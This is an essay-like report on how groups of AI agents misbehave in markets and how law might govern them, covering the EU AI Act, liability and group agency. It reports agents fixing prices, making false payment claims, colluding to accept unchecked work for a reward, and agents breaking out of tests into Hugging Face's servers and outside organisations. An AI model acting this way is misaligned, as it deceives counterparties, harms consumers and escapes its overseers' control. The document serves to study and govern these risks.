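These results are a problem for the proposed transaction log. If every seller can read it, each can see immediately when a rival cuts its price, which sellers need to know to keep a cartel together. The market would be safer if overseers could read the whole log but competitors could not.

Agents that can talk may agree on prices openly. The emails that Li and colleagues studied came from Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated business contest where Anderson had reported cartels. In 20 runs, agents running on 13 models each managed a vending machine business for a simulated year, usually against three competitors. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion. In one email, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent suggested to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

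About a fifth of the emails that the main judge flagged concerned collusion, and these made up between 2% and 3% of all emails. Roughly two-thirds of the flagged emails contained a false claim. An agent that had recently received a flagged email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that agents copy one another's cheating.

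The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which contradicted bank records that the sender could check. In 73% of these cases, the sender had read those records within the previous simulated day. Keeping accurate records may therefore not be enough to keep agents honest, and a market might also have to compare their claims with the records automatically, as the researchers did.

Agents can collude even in a simple auction. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a report on LessWrong, describes agents whose only goal was to maximise their total profit and who could use an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. The instructions described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged it from considering whether a cartel was legal.

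### Why penalties may fail

Tomašev and colleagues propose to discourage collusion by confiscating the bonds of agents that collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would stop collusion once it has begun. Its experiments use a task designed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must verify each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy, while a reward favours accepting it. Pairs often end up accepting work that neither has checked.

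Cahyono saved the agents' histories at that point and continued them under different conditions, using GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs kept accepting unchecked work after learning that the reward had stopped, and a financial penalty had no significant effect. Replacing one of the two agents ended the collusion if the reward had stopped, though the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work from the newcomer. If the reward remained, the new pair also began to collude, even when the newcomer ran on a different model.

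Erasing all of the agents' memory always ended the collusion, but erasing only part often did not. Repairing the fault that had prevented proper checks also worked, and the agents then rejected faulty work as reliably as agents with no history of collusion. The task made honest success impossible, so these experiments don't show how often agents would collude in an ordinary market. They suggest that a market's operators should look for a broken rule before raising fines. Agents with permanent identities and long memories may also be harder to reform than ones that start afresh, which is a drawback of basing trust on reputation.

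### When every agent makes the same choice

Agents can damage a market without colluding if they all make the same choice. Suppose that 1,000 agents each need one delivery and can choose among ten couriers, each with room for 150 orders. If the agents choose at random, each courier gets about 100 orders and can deliver them all. If every agent picks the courier with the best rating, 850 orders fail while the other nine couriers stand idle. The top-rated courier fills up even if only about 6% of the agents always choose it and the rest choose at random.

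Chopra, in *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, compares this with navigation apps that send every driver down the same side street. People learn about an option at different times, which spreads out their choices, but millions of agents could discover it and reach the same conclusion within milliseconds. Chopra proposes building variation into the protocols that agents use to find and compare options, and simulating whole populations of agents before deploying them.

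For example, the market could show each agent a different random selection of three couriers. Some customers would never see the best one, but they would still do better than if all the agents rushed to the same courier. Each customer would do even better by getting around the rule, so the market would have to enforce it. Automatic brakes would also help by slowing a rush once it had begun, but they wouldn't provide information about where else to go.

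### What insulation costs

The proposal's central difficulty is that agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every connection that lets them do so could also let something harmful out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They suggest that people approve consequential actions, but doubt that people could keep up. If each review takes one minute and reviewers work eight hours a day, a market with a million consequential actions a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take 21 reviewers, but software would then have to decide which actions are risky.

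Competition may also draw trade away from the safest market. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, and buyers who can't tell which agents are safer will prefer the cheaper ones. The researchers hope certified agents could charge a higher price. That might work for the bakeries, which stand to lose their own data, but it is less likely to work when buyers would be paying to protect someone else.

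A single company can't solve this by keeping its own agents in a protected market, because everyone's choices determine how open the agent economy is. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, much like the one Critch's company boards face. Voluntary sandboxes therefore seem most promising where one institution already controls access, as a card network or a stock exchange does. Elsewhere, governments would probably have to make some rules compulsory.

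### People outside the trade

Prices reflect what buyers and sellers want, but not the harm a trade does to anyone else. Tomašev and colleagues would correct this by taxing harmful side effects. In their example, agents share a database, and each entry that mostly repeats existing material makes searching slower and less accurate for the rest. An agent would pay a high fee to submit text that is 95% redundant, but little to add something new.

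This tax is a good solution for a database, where software can measure the harm and the victims are other users of the market. It is much harder to put a price on a town's loss of jobs or a gradual loss of political influence. Somebody has to notice the harm, estimate it and have the authority to charge for it, so the tax depends on the kind of government that the market was supposed to make less necessary.

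People in the market may also lose out without knowing it. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model got better prices. In two simulated runs, it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike for $38. People with the weaker model rated their deals almost as fair as people with the stronger model did, since they couldn't see what the other model would have achieved.

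Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of the market's currency to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result would count as fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They admit that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other protection.

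### Governing the waters

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue more broadly for governing the environment that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. The captains who turned back have empty holds and less reason to do so again. Agents trained to behave well could be in the same position among agents that were not, without fines or reputations to make restraint worthwhile.

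Bariach and Law still consider training safe agents essential, but want equal investment in the conditions under which agents interact. Market experiments mostly support this view. The same DeepSeek model colluded with one patient rival but hardly at all with four, and Cahyono's agents stopped colluding when somebody repaired the system around them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation in a market that had no safeguards against it, so the quality of individual agents also matters a great deal.

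The fishing story also needs a harbourmaster with authority over all hundred boats. Bariach and Law cite Thomas Hobbes, who thought people escape constant conflict by submitting to a sovereign. Tomašev and colleagues warn against that much central control in a market of agents, because a powerful company, or even a patchwork AGI, could capture the system and use its safeguards against everyone else. Baronchelli thinks a single sovereign is unlikely, and expects a few platforms that govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as existing financial markets do. The test of this arrangement would be whether a person harmed by many agents' combined actions can reach somebody able to put it right.

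## Who answers in law for what a group of agents does

An agent owns nothing, so anyone it harms has to find a person or company that can be made to pay. This is fairly easy when one company runs one agent. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a customer who, in November 2022, asked Air Canada's support agent about bereavement fares. The agent wrongly told him that he could pay full price and claim the discount later. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the agent had said, but a tribunal made it pay.

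A group of agents may cause harm that involves dozens of companies, none of which chose it. The European Union, which has one of the most detailed laws on AI, is now deciding whether to use that law against two companies whose agents broke out of tests in 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on the "provider". This is the company that develops a model and places it on the European market, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure, according to a summary by Metaverse Law.

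These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to models and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that few people would evaluate the models.

Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October it was looking into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these documents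 insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU.

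### Does the Act cover a company's own tests?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the July attack at all. The agents were taking an internal test, and nearly all of those in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Three provisions could put such a test outside the law:

- Article 3(63) says that a model doesn't count as general-purpose while a company uses it for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.
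- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that somebody develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act leaves a structural gap because its definitions tie its duties to a model's release. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

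*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed case that the Act covers internal deployment. When a company uses a model for its own work, it usually connects the model to tools and software, which makes what the Act calls an AI system. A company that supplies such a system for its own use in the Union has arguably put it into service. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so a model could be on the market even if it has no customers.

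Pistillo also reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals. That law is more lenient towards laboratory research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year than towards research aimed at a product. On this reading, training a model to show a dangerous fault so that researchers can study it would be scientific research, but using a powerful model to help build a company's next product probably would not.

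But even this reading may not cover the July test. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) arguably exempts testing before a company starts using a model internally. The answer therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work, and whether any of that use was in the Union. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The escape involved Hugging Face's real servers, but it fits poorly with the Act's definition of such testing, which is a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

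The Commission may have a better argument, because a provider's duties for a model on the market cover the model's whole life, including development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. California's law is clearer because it explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The EU could settle much of the dispute by adding a similar requirement to its own law.

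### Why a group doesn't fit

The Act could also treat agents in the same group differently. A small share of the agents in the July attack ran on a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was on the European market at the time and the research model was not, the Act might cover those agents but not the others, even though all of them used the same message board.

The Act's rules on systemic risk have a similar problem. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The number of copies running doesn't affect this threshold, so a model just below it falls outside the presumption whether it runs one agent or a million. The Commission can designate a model for other reasons, including its reach, but it would still be assessing a model rather than a group of agents. If general ability belonged to a network of modest models, as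 in the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the Commission might have no model to designate.

A group can also combine models from several providers. Suppose agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fix prices together. Each company could carefully assess its own model and find nothing wrong, and no company is the provider of the combination.

Reporting has been easier so far because OpenAI ran all the agents in the July attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of that incident but may not require reports of future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the attack.

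### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "problem of many hands" to cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Groups of agents could make such cases common.

Suppose 300 clinics buy medicines through an online marketplace, each using a purchasing agent from the same software company. The marketplace has 10,000 packs of an antibiotic, and each clinic normally orders 20. One morning the stock looks low, so every agent orders 40. The orders come to 12,000 packs, so the last 50 clinics get nothing, and a patient at one of them becomes seriously ill.

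Four parties contributed to this:

- The developer trained a model that orders extra when supplies look low, which is sensible for a single buyer.
- The software company, which is the deployer, let the agents order without approval.
- The clinics, which are the users, set generous spending limits.
- The marketplace, which is the platform, had no limit on how much each customer could buy.

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without what the defendant did. If any one clinic had ordered its usual 20 packs, the marketplace would still have been 1,980 short, so by this test no clinic caused the shortage. The developer, the software company and the marketplace could each have prevented it, but each made an ordinary choice that would have been harmless without the other two. A patient who has to prove that somebody was careless might lose against all of them.

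### Who should pay

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers the patient some help. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for the harm a defect causes, even if they weren't careless. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it, so the directive could cover some failures that arise from several agents acting together. But the patient still has to show a defect, and only individuals can claim, so a clinic that lost money would need a different legal basis for its claim.

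Lawmakers could go further and make the software company, as deployer, strictly liable for harm its agents caused, even if the company was not at fault and the product was not defective. The patient would then know whom to sue, and the company would have a reason to set safer limits. But the company controls neither the model nor the marketplace. Some risks arise only when agents interact with their environment, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out, so the company might not find the problem by testing its own product. It might also be too small to pay. And if the clinics had bought agents from twelve companies, the court would still have to decide which of those companies to hold liable.

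Shared liability deals better with that last problem. Suppose a court awards the patient €1 million and assigns 40% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the software company and 30% to the marketplace. If each owes only its own share and the software company is bankrupt, the patient gets €700,000. If they are jointly liable, the patient can collect the full amount from the developer or the marketplace, which then has to recover what it can from the others. This protects the patient but gives claimants a reason to sue the richest company, even if its part was small.

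Courts have divided liability without knowing exactly who did what. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A court could similarly divide the cost of the antibiotic shortage among twelve software companies by the size of their agents' orders.

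Insurance could ensure there is money to pay claims, but it works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about €1 million in a typical year and very rarely more than €2 million. If all the customers' agents run on the same model and fail together, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe €100 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves in the second case. An insurer might sensibly charge less to customers whose agents run on an unusual model.

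In the antibiotic example, a duty on the platform would work best. Only the marketplace could see all the orders, and a limit of 30 packs per clinic would have kept the total to 9,000. The limit would also have prevented the illness, whereas the other remedies mainly compensate victims afterwards. But some groups of agents interact on the open internet, where there may be no platform to regulate. Strict liability for deployers is more useful there, provided that victims can find them through a reliable identifier.

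### Prices that rise without an agreement

All these remedies apply only if the law treats the harm as a wrong, and it may not if agents learn to keep prices high without an agreement. EU competition law prohibits agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which they knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. US law requires some kind of agreement. A company can lawfully watch its rivals' prices and adjust its own.

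Existing law can probably deal with agents that send each other messages and agree on a minimum price, as they have in several experiments. Baronchelli quotes Thomas Hobbes's view that a representative who makes an authorised agreement "bindeth thereby the author", meaning the person who gave the authority. A company that authorises an agent to set prices would struggle to argue that it had no part in the resulting cartel.

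The law's powers are much less clear when agents don't exchange messages. Baronchelli describes a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs consistently charged more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and showed that small, harmless-looking changes in the instructions affected how far prices rose. A company might therefore cause higher prices by how it words its agents' instructions, without intending to or knowing it.

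A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice might cover some cases in between. The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system, sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. If courts decide that a company knows whatever its AI agent has read, every seller that stays silent after a suggestion appears on a shared listings board could be presumed to have taken part. The ruling would still not cover agents that respond only to prices.

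Banning high prices would catch innocent sellers. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers reacted to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $23,698,655.93, though the sellers had not colluded. A better solution is to let regulators change the rules of a market without having to prove an agreement, as Britain's competition authority can after a market investigation. For example, a regulator might delay the publication of prices so that sellers' agents cannot respond immediately to every cut.

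### When a group is an agent

If no member can fairly answer for what a group does, perhaps the group itself should. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents, with beliefs and goals of their own. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), List says that to be an agent, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to pursue them by interacting with that environment. A crowd flowing through a square has patterns that no individual planned, but it is not an agent.

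A group also needs reasonably consistent judgments to act on. Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments, just as it can make a group's preferences form a cycle. Suppose three managers agree that they should cancel a contract only if the supplier delivered late and the contract allows cancellation for lateness.

| Voter | Was the delivery late? | Does the contract allow cancellation for lateness? | Should we cancel? |
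|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for cancelling and then refuses to cancel. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always turn consistent individual judgments into complete and consistent group judgments if it treats all members equally and decides each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

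The managers could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers determine the third. They would then cancel the contract, although two of the three managers thought they shouldn't. The decision would follow from the group's own reasons, which no majority of its members accepts together. This is an important part of List and Pettit's case that a group can be an agent distinct from its members.

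A group can also perform better than its members without being an agent. If three people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which an imaginary student who gave the most common answer to each question did much better than the average real student. That imaginary student had no goals, and a team of agents that votes on answers could also have none.

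The agents behind the July attack come closer to meeting List's conditions. They had a shared picture of their environment on the message board, including a mistaken belief about the scorer. They pursued a goal that outlasted individual members, since the founder handed its research to a successor and some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. They also acted on the outside world, most obviously by breaking into Hugging Face.

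The case is weakest on consistency. The agents had rules for vetoing a proposal or protecting a file, but no reliable procedure for deciding what the group believed or wanted. One agent could veto an email as unethical while hundreds of others continued a break-in. The group was probably a weak, short-lived agent, more like an improvised campaign than a company. Moltbook doesn't qualify as a group agent because its agents mostly had no common goal and seldom answered one another.

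### Why agency is not legal personhood

A group does not become a legal person just by being an agent. Agency depends on what the group can do, whereas legal personhood is a status the law grants, with rights such as owning property and duties such as paying damages. A criminal gang may be an agent without being a legal person, and a shell company with no staff is a legal person even though it hardly acts for itself.

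List sees corporate liability as a possible model for closing "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held responsible for a harm. A company can be made to pay even if none of its employees is liable. But List also asks how anyone would punish an AI system, which may not have assets to take away as a company does. The July group had no assets, but OpenAI had assets and is already a legal person.

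D'Souza thinks the economy will need AI "principals" that can take responsibility themselves. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government has considered giving AI-run corporations legal status. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, partly because the systems are swarm-like and it is hard to say what the person would be. They want natural persons to stay in control.

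Making agents a legal person could also leave their victims without full compensation. A company could register its agents as a separate legal person, give that person €10,000 and let it trade. If the agents caused €1 million of harm, the victims could recover only 1% of it, unless a court made the company pay the rest. Personhood would help victims only if the law also required enough capital or insurance, and lawmakers could require those of the company directly.

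### Divide authority or ban large groups?

Baronchelli argues in a November essay that responsibility for individual bargains isn't enough. When thousands of agents trade, they settle on prices, standard terms and ideas about which offers to take seriously. Nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail, even though the agents' owners authorised each bargain. These terms can also disadvantage people who have no agent. Baronchelli cites research in which AI assistants choosing between similar products or academic papers favoured those described in AI-written prose.

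This is why Baronchelli wants to divide powers among institutions. In the antibiotic case, for example, the marketplace could set order limits, while an independent regulator could inspect its records and a court could award the patient compensation, so that the marketplace would not judge its own rules.

The strongest reply is that dividing authority can recreate the problem of many hands among the institutions themselves. Each might think another was responsible for stopping a rush of orders, and agents could empty the warehouse before the institutions had finished discussing it. This is a good reason to give one institution the power to stop trading in an emergency, but not to let it also write the rules and hear complaints, because those jobs can wait until the emergency is over.

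Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large groups of agents, arguing that agents need human supervision and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport bases the case for a ban partly on the July attack and other intrusions by OpenAI's agents. Google DeepMind's researchers hope that agents will monitor one another but, as Davenport points out, admit that this is an unsolved problem.

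Davenport is right that no person could have read all the July group's messages as they appeared. The best objection to a ban is that the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. In the price experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient sellers colluded far more than five did. A single agent can also act too fast for anybody to follow. And a limit of ten agents per owner would still allow a million agents, each with a different owner.

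A ban would also stop useful work, such as the search for security flaws by Anthropic's agents. A more workable rule would limit each company to the number of agents it can show it is able to monitor and stop. OpenAI would have failed that test, because it didn't connect the July attack to its agents until the attack was over.
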